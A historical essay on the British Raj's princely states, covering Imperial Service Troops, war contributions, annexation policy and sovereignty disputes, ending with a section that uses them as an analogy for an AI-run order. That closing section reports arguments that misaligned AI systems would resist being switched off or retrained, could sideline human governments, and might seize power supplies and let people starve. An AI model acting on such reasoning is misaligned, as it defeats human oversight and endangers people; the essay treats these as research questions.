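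The government also decided which offers to accept. The Raja of Sirmur, a small hill state, offered two Maxim machine guns and 500 infantry. Beatson recorded that the government thought 150 infantry and 30 sappers, or military engineers, would be more valuable. The Raja later turned his infantry into sappers as well. They were much less of a threat than 500 infantry with machine guns, and they built roads on the frontier and worked on a railway.

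By 1903 the scheme had 15,434 fighting men and 2,187 in transport units. Only Kashmir supplied artillery, with 379 gunners. It had a long mountain frontier to guard, and its army had decades of experience fighting there. The other states supplied cavalry, infantry, sappers, camel troops and transport. The infantry's first rifle was the Snider, which the British Army had begun to replace in 1871.

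These arrangements reduced the danger of training the princes' soldiers. A regiment that had no artillery and depended on British arsenals for its weapons could not have fought the British for long. In peacetime it remained in its own state, away from other princes' troops. Its men were also their ruler's subjects, unlike many in the old contingents, so he had more control over them.

The new troops soon saw service. Kashmir provided most of the men for a British expedition against the mountain states of Hunza and Nagar in 1891. Four years later its riflemen were besieged with two British officers at Reshun, on the way to Chitral. One of the officers, Lieutenant Edwardes, reported that they had been steady under heavy fire, although he had met them only that month. Transport trains from Gwalior and Jaipur supplied the force that marched to relieve Chitral, and Alwar's infantry went to China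 in 1900. Rampur's cavalry, however, had not served in the field by 1903.

### The offers of 1914

When war broke out in August 1914, twenty-seven states maintained Imperial Service Troops, and all of them offered every unit they had. By 9 September the Viceroy had accepted contingents from twelve states, as well as a camel corps from Bikaner, according to Hansard (1914). More contingents followed. The historian Tony McClenaghan put the states' contribution at nearly 22,000 troops, of whom 18,500 served overseas, in a talk reported in The Tribune's *Maharajas helped British in WW I*. doc.surf's *Indian Army during World War I* gives 26,000 overseas, perhaps because it counts replacements or non-combatants.

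Some rulers wanted to fight in person. The 1914-1918-online encyclopedia article *Responses to the War (India)* says that Sir Pertab Singh, the elderly regent of Jodhpur, threatened a hunger strike if the British would not let him go. He went with the sixteen-year-old Maharaja. Ganga Singh of Bikaner offered 25,000 men, an extravagant promise, since his Imperial Service camel corps had numbered 492 in 1903.

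The states also gave money and equipment. These are some of the larger contributions:

| State | Money | Other help |
|---|---|---|
| Hyderabad | 6 million rupees for two cavalry regiments | A regiment in Egypt and Palestine; 100 men to train horses |
| Mysore | 5 million rupees, and nearly 3.3 million from state funds put into the war loan | A cavalry regiment |
| Gwalior | An interest-free loan of 5 million rupees | Motor ambulances, six aeroplanes and a hospital ship |
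| Baroda | 500,000 rupees | |

The figures for Hyderabad come from Hansard's *Aid from Princes and People*, a statement of October 1915, and *The War Services of Indian States*. Deccan Herald's *Princely Mysore and WW I* gives Mysore's investment in the war loan, and Scroll.in gives the terms of Gwalior's loan and Baroda's gift. Time's *Foreign News* later put the Nizam's gifts for the whole war at 40 million rupees. This need not conflict with the smaller total for Hyderabad, which covers only his offer for the two regiments.

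### Tanga and Haifa

The East African campaign began with a defeat in November 1914 at Tanga, a port in German East Africa, where roughly 1,000 defenders drove a landing force of about 8,000 men from India back to its ships within days. One of the force's two brigades was mostly Imperial Service infantry, including battalions from Kashmir. But the worst failures were in regular battalions of the Indian Army, parts of which broke under fire. Kashmir's riflemen fought their way into the town before the general retreat. Their brigade had existed only since August, so its battalions had had little time to learn to work together. The Eden Commission's advice against exercising different states' troops together was a sensible precaution against revolt, but it was poor preparation for fighting in a joint brigade.

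The Patiala Lancers, a state cavalry regiment, fought poorly in a skirmish at Mahadat in Egypt on 29 April 1915. Their Maharaja wrote to remind them that they were upholding "the honour of my house". He evidently felt their failure as his own, which was one way the British benefited from leaving the regiments in the princes' names.

The states' best-known victory came at Haifa, on the coast of Palestine, on 23 September 1918. The Jodhpur Lancers charged the Ottoman defences along the narrow strip between Mount Carmel and the river Kishon, while men of the Mysore Lancers climbed the mountain to attack the guns. They took the town and more than 1,300 prisoners with few losses. Live History India's *The Indian Army* also credits Hyderabad's forces. Poland and Soviet Russia fought large cavalry battles in 1920, so its claim that Haifa was the last ever fought is wrong. The Ottoman army in Palestine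 had been collapsing since the main British attack four days earlier, but charging machine guns on horseback still took discipline. Three years after Mahadat, the victory showed that state cavalry was fit for more than parades.

### A small share of India's war

According to 1914-1918-online's *Warfare 1914-1918 (India)*, the Indian Army had 150,000 Indian combatants in July 1914, and the states had another 20,000 men. The princes therefore supplied more than a tenth of the trained Indian soldiers available when the war began. That proportion shrank as the Indian Army expanded. India sent 1,215,318 men overseas during the war (Gupta 2014). McClenaghan's 18,500 is about 1.5 per cent of that total, though the states had a fifth of India's population. This excludes state subjects who joined the Indian Army directly, so it understates the contribution of the states' people.

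The princes' share of the money was also small. India gave Britain £100 million towards the war, partly raised through bonds, and spent another £121.5 million on its own forces in the five years to 1919. The Nizam's six million rupees were worth about £400,000. Even if Time's much higher figure is right, his gifts came to less than three per cent of the £100 million.

These percentages understate the troops' value to the British, because the troops were ready in 1914, when trained men were scarce. The Nizam's support also had political value. The Ottoman sultan claimed to be caliph, the leader of the world's Muslims, and had called on them to fight Britain. The Nizam, India's leading Muslim prince, instead paid for a regiment that fought the sultan's army.

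### Whether the states had a choice, and who paid

The government always maintained that the scheme was voluntary, and a minister told the Commons in September 1909 that it rested on the princes' own offers (Hansard, 1909). Some states used this freedom. Indore sent no horses to the South African war when other states did, and four states got their money back for the horses they supplied. Kapurthala gave up its Imperial Service cavalry. Bhavnagar had promised 342 horsemen but had only 157 in 1902. According to Beatson's list, the rest would come when finances allowed.

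But a prince made his offer to a government that could remove him, and after the Nizam's example, a prince who offered nothing would have stood out. Some rulers did not have the power to offer anything. In 1889 the British made the Maharaja of Kashmir hand his powers to a council under the Resident's supervision. The state formed its Imperial Service brigade the next year, and the Viceroy's government later praised the Maharaja for having "loyally reorganized" his army. Beatson's list of chiefs in 1903 includes five children, among them the rulers of Patiala and Alwar. Their states kept paying for regiments while the British had final authority over how they were governed.

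The states paid for the troops from their revenues, so the cost fell mainly on taxpayers, few of whom had any say in the matter. Time remarked that the Nizam could treat the whole revenue of his state as his own. In many states it was therefore hard to tell a prince's personal gift from public money. Lee-Warner argued that the scheme saved money because a state could replace a large, inefficient army with a small, good one. In Kashmir the army fell from 22,398 men at the end of 1888 to 9,965 in March 1890. Cutting some 12,000 soldiers' jobs must have reduced the wage bill, but Sambyal still thought that bringing the remaining troops up to the new standard put the state under great financial stress.

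### What the rulers wanted in return

Many princes wanted honours, which the British could grant at little expense. The Raja of Sirmur had gained a knighthood and two more guns in his salute for sending 200 men to the Afghan war of 1878–80. McClenaghan found that the rulers who had begun to reform their states had larger aims. They thought their help in the First World War obliged the British to interfere less with them and to put India on a more equal footing with self-governing dominions such as Canada. Princes also pressed for Indians to receive proper commissions as army officers, which the British had almost entirely denied them.

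Ganga Singh signed the Treaty of Versailles for India, and the British made political concessions to the princes as a group. Individual rulers had less success with their own largest demands. The Nizam, for example, had given more than anyone but did not get Berar back.

In 1920 the Indian States Forces scheme replaced the Imperial Service Troops and let the states expand their armies, though many could not afford to train or equip more men. The British were still reluctant to trust Indian troops with machine guns and heavy artillery. Some princes whose regiments had just spent four years fighting for the empire took this as an insult.

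## Restraint or cheaper control: the historians' debate

In 1920 the princes had less control over their armies, courts and railways than in 1858, but they still had their states. Historians disagree about whether the British had shown restraint or had found a cheaper way to control the states.

### What Britain annexed after 1858

Iyer (2010), in *Direct versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India*, used 1991 district boundaries to work out when and how each district of modern India came under direct British rule. Of 415 districts, 269 had belonged to British India.

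| Period | All districts taken | By lapse | For misrule | By cession or grant | By conquest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1757–1805 | 163 | 0 | 1 | 56 | 106 |
| 1806–1847 | 71 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 68 |
| 1848–1856 | 34 | 16 | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| 1857–1947 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The only district gained after 1856 is Panchmahals, in Gujarat, which Sindhia gave up in exchange for other land. Delhi and Farrukhabad, which the British declared annexed after the revolt, do not appear as new gains, presumably because British officials had governed both for decades. Iyer classed each district by the status of its larger part, so her table could miss the annexation of a very small state. It also leaves out Burma and most of the hill country of the north-east. Even so, the British took 34 districts in nine years and only one in the next ninety.

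Canning also gave some land back, reversing two of Dalhousie's lapses (Baghat and the Udaipur in central India) and Dalhousie's decision to annex Ajaigarh. According to *A Study of British Relations with the Native States of India, 1858–62*, the government decided the fate of about ten states between 1856 and 1862 and annexed none of them by lapse. The legal claim to annex by lapse survived, however. Lord Lansdowne issued 17 more adoption sanads in 1890, from which the article infers that lapse still applied to rulers without one.

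Britain continued to annex territory outside the Indian princely states. It took a strip of lowland from Bhutan in 1865 and absorbed hill tracts on the borders of Assam. The largest gain was Upper Burma. British and Indian troops captured its capital, Mandalay, in November 1885 and sent King Thibaw into exile in India. Lord Dufferin, the Viceroy, proclaimed the annexation on 1 January 1886.

The annexation of Upper Burma was hard to reconcile with the Queen's proclamation of 1858, which said she desired no more territory. But it did not break her promises to the princes, because Upper Burma was an independent kingdom with its own foreign policy, and Britain had never guaranteed its dynasty. King Thibaw's dealings with France were one reason the British removed him. They had evidently come to understand the proclamation as protecting rulers who already accepted British supremacy.

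Five years later, on the same frontier, the British conquered Manipur and gave it back to a child of its ruling family, although Manipuris had killed a Chief Commissioner. Manipur's status as a protected state seems to have saved it from annexation. The comparison is imperfect, since Upper Burma had teak, rubies and French rivals nearby, while Manipur was poor. Even in Burma, the British left the Shan chiefs in office in the eastern hills. Lee-Warner thought the chiefs' states might count as part of British India, so it could be hard to distinguish an annexed territory from a preserved one.

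### What each explanation predicts

Most historians of the princely states combine several explanations for the states' survival. Each explanation predicts something the others do not, so they are easier to test separately.

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Principled retreat | Britain keeps states that it could safely and profitably take, and Conservatives are keener to keep them than Liberals |
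| Fearful retreat | Annexation resumes as the memory of 1857 fades |
| Bargain with clients | Concessions to the princes rise and fall with Britain's need for their help |
| Economy | Britain keeps a state where direct rule would lose money and takes it where direct rule would pay |
| Emptied crown | A ruler's own choices make little difference to how his state is governed |
| Divided sovereignty | Both sides argue over jurisdiction in legal terms and change their theories when their interests change |

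### Principle and fear

*British Conservatism and the Indian Revolt* presents the proclamation of 1858 as the Conservatives' response to the revolt. On this account, it committed the Crown to uphold India's political, social and cultural differences from Britain, and later Conservatives strengthened the commitment. Lord Cranborne's opposition to annexing Mysore is good evidence for this view. He thought the Raja's rights ended with his life, so the British could lawfully take the state, but he still wanted it to continue under an Indian ruler.

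But Cranborne, by then Lord Salisbury, later led the government that annexed Upper Burma. The parties also did not divide over the princes as the theory predicts. Sir Charles Wood, a Liberal minister, accepted Canning's guarantee of successions, and a Liberal government completed the return of Mysore in 1881. Conservative principle may well have helped start the policy, but it cannot explain why Liberals continued it.

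Fear explains the timing better. The British stopped annexing states immediately after a revolt that had nearly cost them northern India, which fits Metcalf's account of shaken official confidence. But fear alone explains less well why the policy lasted, since it should have weakened with time. By 1891 the army had faced no general rising for over thirty years, and the government still did not annex Manipur.

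Canning's guarantee probably helped to sustain the fear. Before 1860 a prince might believe that the British had annexed a neighbour for reasons specific to that state. Once they had made the same promise to everyone, annexing one state would have led all the other princes to conclude that their own guarantees were worthless. Even a Viceroy who cared nothing for the Queen's honour therefore had a practical reason to keep her word. This makes it hard to separate principle from fear in the later cases, because both led officials to the same decision.

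### A bargain with clients

In *The Princes of India in the Twilight of Empire* (1978), Barbara Ramusack described the British and the princes as patron and clients. The British gave protection, titles and a secure succession, and the princes gave loyalty, soldiers and political support. Ian Copland also treated the princes as political actors with something to offer.

The chronology supports the view that the British and the princes struck a bargain. The British interfered freely under Curzon, when they felt secure, then drew back in 1909, when they wanted help against nationalists. They made their largest concessions between 1917 and 1920, after the princes had sent troops to the war. We would not expect this pattern if the British had been acting on principle or to save money. The bargain explains less well why some two hundred states of under ten square miles survived, since they had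 almost nothing to offer. They seem to have survived because the British had stopped annexing states in general.

In a chapter called "The Price of Union", Lee-Warner compared what the princes received from Britain with what they gave in return. He listed their benefits as defence by sea and land, the use of British harbours, railways and colleges, and the knowledge that British troops would restore order if their subjects rebelled. He recalled that in 1739 a Persian army had carried off plunder worth an estimated £32 million from Delhi. In return, the princes owed loyalty, had given up their foreign relations, and had handed Britain "a blank cheque against their resources" in an emergency. He thought these obligations moderate, and lighter than those the American states had accepted for their own union, because those states had let a central government tax them.

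Lee-Warner's comparison leaves out that the American states had a vote in the Congress that set their taxes. He also counted the suppression of revolts as a benefit to the states, though it mainly benefited their rulers. Still, his figures do not suggest that the British kept the princes chiefly to extract money from them. Much of the tribute was older than British protection. The payments from Kathiawar, for example, had belonged to the Peshwa until the Company took them over in 1817. Bariya, a small state in Gujarat, had paid 12,000 rupees a year expressly for protection since 1824. In 1892 the British let its Raja keep the money for public works, on condition that he abolished his transit duties.

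### What direct rule would have cost

Michael Fisher's *Indirect Rule in India* (1991) traced the system of Residents from 1764 to 1858 and showed how few Europeans the Company needed to control a court. The Crown inherited this thinly staffed system. The political service is usually put at about 150 officers in the twentieth century, some of whom worked on the frontiers or around the Persian Gulf. The Indian Civil Service, which supplied most senior officials in British India, had roughly a thousand. On these round numbers, there was one political officer for about 420,000 people in the states and one civil servant for about 240,000 in British India.

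That gap is smaller than one would expect from the phrase "cheap control". Britain saved more on the lower ranks, because each state paid its own judges, police and tax collectors, mostly at Indian salaries. In Mysore after 1862, British methods more than quadrupled spending on European salaries, which gives some idea of the difference.

Several states also paid for British troops. Lee-Warner gave these amounts, apart from the one for Mysore, which comes from the terms of 1881:

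| State | Annual contribution in rupees |
|---|---|
| Mysore | 3.5 million |
| Gwalior | Land, for a British force costing at least 1.6 million |
| Travancore | 800,000 |
| Cochin | 200,000 |
| Kutch | Slightly under 200,000 |

The British could use these troops anywhere in the empire, so the payments supported the general army as well as the state's own defence. Among the states Iyer studied, tribute ranged from nothing to 28 per cent of revenue.

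The princes also taxed more heavily than the British did. Iyer found that the states raised 3.42 rupees a head in the 1890s, compared with 2.47 in British India. If annexation had brought a state's taxes down to the British level, its revenue would have fallen by more than a quarter. The British already got some money from the princes' subjects without governing them, through the salt tax and duties on goods that came through British ports.

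An inequality shows how these amounts fit together. For the British treasury, annexing a state paid only if

**R > A + T + M + ΔE**

R is the revenue the British would take over, less the pensions they would owe the ruling family. A is the cost of governing the territory directly, including officials, courts and any extra garrison. T is the tribute or subsidy the state already paid, which must be subtracted from the gain because the British would have received it anyway. M is the cost of replacing the troops the state supplied.

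ΔE is the amount by which annexing a state raises the expected damage from revolt, which is the probability of revolt multiplied by the damage it would do. It has to include revolts both in the annexed state and in other states whose rulers are alarmed by the annexation. Nobody could measure ΔE, and officials who wanted to annex a state could set it near zero, as Dalhousie in effect did for Satara.

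Mysore is the best case to examine because British officers were already running the state and knew what it cost. In 1865–66 it had an ordinary surplus of nearly 800,000 rupees. If this was what remained after the state had paid its officials, the subsidy of 2.45 million and the Raja's income, and if annexation would have left the family's income unchanged, then R − A was 3.25 million. Britain was already receiving 2.45 million of this as the subsidy (T), so it would have gained 800,000 rupees a year. M was small because Mysore had little cavalry. Annexation would therefore have paid unless the British put ΔE at several hundred thousand rupees a year or more.

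On these figures, London gave up about 7 per cent of the state's receipts when it refused to annex in 1867. Ministers may have thought that alarming the other princes would cost more, or they may not have been calculating in this way at all. They had also reserved the right to set new terms, and could expect to recover some of the money. When the British set those terms in 1881, they raised the subsidy to 3.5 million rupees. With that figure for T, annexation would have lost 250,000 rupees a year, even without counting the risk of revolt.

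The second result depends on the family's pension. The Raja's fixed allowance had been 350,000 rupees, and stopping it alone would have made annexation profitable again. But a subsidy had another advantage over a surplus, because Mysore owed it even in a famine. The famine of the 1870s left Mysore in debt, whereas under annexation the loss would have fallen on the Government of India.

Saving money therefore explains the bargain of 1881 better than the decision of 1867. It also does not easily explain why annexation stopped when it did. Fisher's book shows that Residents were cheap in 1848, yet Dalhousie annexed states anyway. Salaries and tribute changed little in 1857, but officials revised their estimate of how much a revolt could cost.

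### Whether the best land had already gone

The British may have stopped annexing states because they already held the territory worth having. By 1857 they governed nearly two-thirds of the districts in Iyer's table, and they had acquired 163 of those before 1806.

The British had chosen the better land to annex. Iyer found that the districts of British India averaged 1,503 millimetres of rain a year, compared with 1,079 in the princely states. The proportion of barren or rocky land was small in both, but more than twice as high in the princely states. About 13 per cent of British districts were coastal, compared with 8 per cent of princely ones. That difference could easily be due to chance, so there is less support for the familiar idea that the British took the coast and left the interior.

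This selection distorts any simple comparison of direct and indirect rule. In the decades after independence, districts that the British had governed had more irrigation and higher crop yields than former princely districts. But when Iyer also compared only the places that were still princely in 1848, some of which Dalhousie then annexed, most of this advantage disappeared.

That result is also evidence against the idea that the British stopped annexing because they ran out of good land. The territory Dalhousie took was, on average, not much better than what he left. If only the quality of the land had mattered, his successors could have kept annexing at the same rate for some time, and annexations should have tailed off gradually instead of stopping. Hyderabad's cotton districts in Berar were certainly worth having, but the British kept control of them by lease instead of annexing them.

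Britain's earlier choice of which territories to annex probably made restraint easier. After 1857 it already held Bengal, the Ganges plain and the main ports, so it could promise to leave the princes the rest. That promise might have been much harder to make in 1800.

### When empires choose indirect rule

Political scientists have tried to explain such choices across many empires. *An Institutional Theory of Direct and Indirect Rule* (2011), by John Gerring and colleagues, covers any relationship in which a dominant unit can decide how much authority to leave to a weaker one, from feudal monarchies to national governments and their regions. It mainly argues that the dominant unit rules more indirectly where the weaker one already has well-developed government institutions, because it can work through them.

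This explanation fits Hyderabad and Travancore, but not the petty chiefships of Gujarat, which kept their separate status with hardly any institutions, or the Sikh kingdom, which lost its independence despite a formidable army and a working revenue system. It also cannot explain the change of policy after 1857, since the states were no better organised in 1860 than in 1850.

Garfias and Sellars (2017) put more weight on the danger of revolt. They studied Mexico in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, where Spain first ruled through the encomienda, a grant that let members of the elite take taxes and labour from the local population. Epidemics then killed much of that population. The shift towards direct rule was stronger where the threat of rebellion had been high before the epidemics. They reasoned that the Crown needed its intermediaries less once revolt was less likely, and that the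 intermediaries had less reason to resist losing their position.

In India, by contrast, the British learned in 1857 that revolt was more dangerous than they had supposed, and they became more committed to keeping their intermediaries. This opposite change supports the same explanation as the Mexican case, but it is much weaker evidence because Canning's government was responding to a single shock, whereas the Mexican evidence comes from a comparison of many districts.

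*On the Origins of Direct Rule*, a study of armed groups and village chiefs in eastern Congo, treats indirect rule as a passing stage. The armed groups at first let chiefs collect taxes for them, but over time they collected more themselves and took over the chiefs' work as judges. The study suggests that rulers depend on local elites while they lack information or legitimacy, and replace them once they have the skill to do so.

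The British had the skill to rule a princely state directly, as they showed by governing Mysore for fifty years before handing it back. They were less confident of their legitimacy after 1857, and perhaps they never felt secure enough to do without the princes. But they governed three-quarters of India's people directly throughout this time, so a lack of legitimacy cannot be the whole explanation. Their promise to the princes also matters. The British had given their word to several hundred rulers, whereas an armed group in Congo could dismiss one chief without having made such a promise to others.

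The expected cost of revolt best explains, of all the terms in the inequality, why annexation stopped when it did, and Canning's guarantee then raised that cost for his successors. On this reading, restraint and cheap control were less opposed than the debate implies. The British held back because annexation had become too dangerous, and once they were committed to the princes they looked for ways to benefit from the arrangement. The new subsidy for Mysore, the lease of Berar and the Imperial Service Troops all came after the guarantee, so they are poor evidence of why the British gave it.

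*British Diplomatic History in Indian Princely States*, a March 2026 article on Hyderabad, Kashmir and Tanjore, concludes that British methods also varied with a state's political importance and internal condition. This is plausible, but the three cases are weak evidence for it. The article describes Kashmir as small, though it was about as large as Hyderabad, and Tanjore's rulers had lost almost all their power long before 1857.

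### An emptied crown

Nicholas Dirks focused more on what British rule had done to the princes than on why the British kept them. In *The Hollow Crown* (1987) he studied Pudukkottai, the small southern state whose Raja had no treaty. Its kings had once ruled by tying followers to them with gifts of land, titles and temple honours. Under British supremacy the gifts of land became fixed property and the honours became ceremonial. Dirks argued that colonial rule had preserved the kingship but removed the politics that gave it meaning.

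Much evidence supports the same conclusion. British officials chose the successors in Baroda and Manipur, trained the heirs and had a say in the choice of dewans. Iyer found that the British deposed a ruler in 21 of 71 states between 1858 and 1947. By Ashton's figures, fifteen rulers had to abdicate or temporarily lost their powers under Curzon alone.

Other writers think this picture makes the princes too passive. The India Forum (2021) objected to the view of indirect rule as a façade of token princes with "white puppeteers" behind it, and complained that most discussions of Indian history leave out the states. Ghosh's review, *Seeing Like a Princely State*, credited Banerjee's study of the eastern states of Cooch Behar and Tripura with dispelling the myth of the puppet prince and showing that India had several regional ideas of sovereignty, each of which developed in its own way.

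Iyer's results suggest that it mattered considerably whether a district had a prince or a British collector, which would be surprising if the crown was empty. She treated rulers' deaths without heirs under Dalhousie as chance events, and estimated that direct British rule had reduced the share of villages with a middle school in 1981 and 1991 by 9 percentage points, against an average of 25 per cent. The share with a proper road was about 20 points lower, against an average of 43 per cent. The gap in schooling already existed in 1911, when only about 5 per cent of people could read and write and literacy was some three points lower in the British districts.

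Baroda introduced compulsory primary education in 1892, while the British did not pass a similar act for the neighbouring Central Provinces until 1920. Iyer suggested that princes had better reasons to invest because they ruled for longer than British officials stayed in their posts. A typical state had four or five rulers between 1858 and 1947, whereas two-thirds of district officers in British India in 1936 had been in their posts for less than a year.

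The estimates depend on few cases, since they include only four of the states that Dalhousie annexed by lapse. When Iyer instead matched districts with similar characteristics, the overall difference in public goods was less than half as large and no longer statistically significant. A British-approved dewan or a minority administration, rather than the ruler, may have built the schools, which would be consistent with Dirks's view that the ruler had become unimportant.

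Iyer also found that the states whose rulers the British deposed for misrule did no better than the districts under direct rule. She took this as a sign that the quality of a prince's government mattered, and thought that the threat of deposition had encouraged other princes to govern well. The first point is persuasive, but the second is harder to establish, because a bad ruler could cause both his own deposition and his state's poor schools even if the threat influenced no other prince.

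The case for the princes' agency also has a selection problem. Khan, in *Princely States and the Making of Modern India*, noted that most recent work concentrates on prominent "model" states, and called for more research on small states and chiefdoms, especially in the north-east. Rulers such as the Gaekwar of Baroda had money, able ministers and considerable freedom, but a chief in Gujarat whose cases went to a British officer had very little freedom, and "hollow crown" may be a fair description of his position.

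### Divided sovereignty

Legal historians have shown that the princes' loss of power was less settled than Dirks's image suggests. Lauren Benton studied how empires grew out of disputes between overlapping courts, and argued that officials turned the outcomes into general rules. Priyasha Saksena applied a similar approach to the princely states in a 2023 book. In *From international to imperial* (2025), a long review of that book, Sarath Pillai agreed that British supremacy did not end the argument over the states' sovereignty. The British had to keep asserting their supremacy case by case.

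Pillai added that the British often insisted on a prince's sovereignty when it helped them dispossess him. After the last Raja of Tanjore died, the Company seized his private property along with what remained of his state. His widow, Kamachee Bai, sued in 1856. The Raja's power had hardly reached beyond his own fort, but the Company's lawyers maintained that he had been as absolute a sovereign as the ruler of England. They argued that everything in the state had therefore belonged to him as sovereign, and that the seizure was an act of state, an act between governments that no ordinary court could review. The Chief Justice of Madras found for the widow, but the Privy Council in London reversed his decision in 1859.

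The deposed Raja of Coorg, a southern state the Company had annexed in 1834, met the same argument in an English court. He came to London and sued for payment on two promissory notes that the Company had taken from him. The judge held that the Raja had owned the notes as a sovereign at war with the Company, so he could not recover the money as a private owner could have.

These cases make it harder to classify British policy as either restraint or control. The British sometimes did not want the princes to look like subjects, because a subject could go to court. Respecting a prince's sovereignty could leave him worse off, as when ministers told the Nawab of Tonk that no British court could try his case. But in 1891, when sovereignty would have protected the princes of Manipur, the government declared that international law did not apply to them.

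The princes used legal arguments too, sometimes with success. In 1868 a court in Travancore convicted John Liddell, a British subject, of theft. The government's chief lawyer in Madras agreed with Liddell that the state had no right to try a European. Madhava Rao, then Travancore's dewan, cited a standard American work on international law to argue that a sovereign could punish crimes committed in his territory, and pointed out that no treaty had taken this right away. Later legislation appointed magistrates to try such cases but did not forbid the states from trying them. Travancore kept the right in theory, under the Resident's supervision.

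In this period the princes generally argued that sovereignty was indivisible within a territory, while officials followed Maine in holding that it could be divided. By the 1930s, when the two sides were discussing a federation of the states with British India, the princes had adopted the view that sovereignty was divisible. They hoped to give up defence, foreign affairs and communications and keep everything else. British officials replied that the division of powers depended on imperial interests, and the princes insisted that it could change only with their consent.

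## Whether an AI-run order would need human intermediaries

Some writers on artificial intelligence expect AI systems to become better than people at running economies and governments. If such systems were in charge, they might govern through existing human authorities, as the British governed through the princes, or without them. No such order exists, so the case for either outcome rests mostly on argument, and history offers only analogies.

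Writers on AI cite the preserved princes as a precedent less often than colonial conquest, usually that of Cortés in Mexico, Pizarro in Peru or the East India Company during its rise. In *The case for AI property rights*, a post last edited in January 2026, Guive Assadi used the princes to argue the other way. He pointed out that the British did not confiscate all property in India, and that some royal houses kept their lands until 1948. In AXRP's *48* (2026), a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, he gave Hyderabad's royal family as an example and added that the Spanish had made the Aztec royal family nobles "to make it easier to run the place". Assadi works for a company that sells training environments to AI developers.

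The princes' survival is a fair answer to the claim that a more advanced society usually takes everything from a weaker one. It is weaker evidence that the losing side keeps what it cares about, because the Nizams kept their throne but never got Berar back, and the comparison leaves out the dynasties that Dalhousie removed. Britain's guarantee also did not bind the next supreme power, independent India, which took over Hyderabad in 1948. If newer AI systems keep replacing older ones, the older systems' guarantees may not bind their successors either.

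### What the princes' services would be worth

The princes gave the British local administration, an authority people already accepted, some insulation against revolt, and soldiers.

The British needed help with administration because they had so few officials in India. An AI system can copy itself, so it would run short of computer chips or electricity before it ran short of officials. Human governments would still have working tax offices, courts and police, and using them might take fewer resources than replacing them, at least at first. In the AXRP interview, Assadi told a story about the Mongols, who planned to kill the people of conquered China and turn the land into pasture until an adviser persuaded them to tax the Chinese instead. The adviser's argument depended on the Chinese producing something the Mongols wanted.

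Accepted authority might stay useful for longer. Canning gave the taluqdars back their estates because the villagers obeyed them, and people might similarly follow a familiar government even if they would resist a machine. But human officials who only passed on decisions made elsewhere would probably lose their standing once citizens noticed, as Dirks thought British supremacy had hollowed out the crown of Pudukkottai.

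Canning also valued the states as breakwaters against revolt. Human governments could do the same for AI systems, but this would matter only if a revolt could hurt the systems. Filan suggested that people could destroy more if the AI systems' possessions were more valuable, though he conceded that the systems might also be much better at security. The added risk of revolt is the ΔE term in the earlier cost comparison. Better security would reduce ΔE and weaken the reason to keep human governments.

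Soldiers would probably lose their value first. The princes' troops mattered in 1914 because trained men were scarce. But *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) noted that armed forces were already investing heavily in swarms of autonomous attack drones. An AI order with such weapons might even avoid using human soldiers, because they can change sides, as Sindhia's did in 1858.

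The British wanted all these services because they wanted revenue and quiet from India's people. If AI systems wanted nothing from the human population, intermediaries would have nothing to deliver.

### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and others, makes a general form of this argument. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot run without human work. A government that needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers has to keep enough of them willing to co-operate. If AI systems did the work and produced the tax revenue, the government could neglect its citizens and still function.

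On this account, nobody has to seize power. Each company or ministry replaces people because its competitors are doing so. The changes reinforce one another. As people lose economic importance, they have less influence over the state, and a state that needs them less has less reason to protect their share of the economy. People might keep their rights on paper throughout.

Some evidence suggests that rulers protect the people they depend on. Governments that rely on oil revenue are often less accountable to their citizens, although scholars dispute how far oil is the cause. Britain also conceded more to the princes as its need for their help grew.

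But the smallest states survived too, so weak rulers could be protected for reasons other than their usefulness. These states also show that formal rights can outlast power, because British officers had taken over the courts of many of their chiefs.

### What trade could protect

Salib and Goldstein thought that law could give AI systems a reason to leave people alone. They began with misaligned systems, which pursue goals people do not want. Under present law, such a system is its maker's property. The maker has a strong incentive to switch it off or retrain it, and a system that can plan has an equally strong incentive to resist. They modelled this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace.

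Their remedy was to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as corporations can. A contract in which each side promised not to destroy the other would be useless, because after a breach nobody would be left to sue. But courts could enforce ordinary trades, such as computing power for a cure for a disease. Each trade leaves both sides a little better off, and over time the gains outweigh what either could get by attacking. In their illustrative game, the greatest total value without contracts was 6,000, while repeated trade produced 10,000.

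They acknowledged that the result requires a game with no fixed number of rounds. If both sides knew which trade would be the last, neither would have any future gains to lose by attacking then. Expecting an attack in the last round, they would have no reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning would rule out co-operation in every earlier round. An AI system that could foresee when human work would become worthless might reason this way.

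Salib and Goldstein's argument therefore depended on human labour staying valuable, and they used comparative advantage to show how it could. Suppose a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant would take an hour and charge $300. The lawyer is faster, but doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she hires the accountant. An AI system that was better than people at everything might hire them for the same reason, to save its scarcest resource for more valuable work.

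The argument depends on what that resource is. Let *a* be the amount of it the system would use to do a job itself, and *h* the amount it would use up by employing a person instead. If the person can be paid in things the system has in plenty, hiring makes sense when

**h < a**

If chips are the scarcest resource, *h* is close to zero, because people do not need chips to live. If energy is scarcest, *h* is larger than *a*, because people need food and heat, and the machine is assumed to do the job more efficiently. Salib and Goldstein accepted that in this second case the system would have an incentive to seize the power supply and let people starve.

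The evidence cited for peace through trade comes from relations between people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. None of these cases involved one side that could do everything the other did, and do it better.

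The princes' treaties show another weakness in the argument, since no independent court could enforce them. Contracts could restrain AI systems while people controlled the courts and the police. Once people lost that control, only the prospect of further trade would give the stronger side a reason to honour its contracts.

### People with nothing to sell

Assadi thought people could keep their property even if nobody wanted their labour. They would live on rents and dividends, and AI systems would leave them alone to avoid undermining property rights in general. He compared this to Alaska, whose wealth he put at about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution and take it, but every owner in America would then fear being next. He argued that AI systems with property of their own would be equally reluctant to seize people's.

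Canning's guarantee worked much like Assadi's scheme, since annexing one state would have alarmed every other prince, and the British feared how they would react. But those princes had reason to identify with the victim, while the AI systems whose reaction matters in Assadi's scheme might not identify with a dispossessed human.

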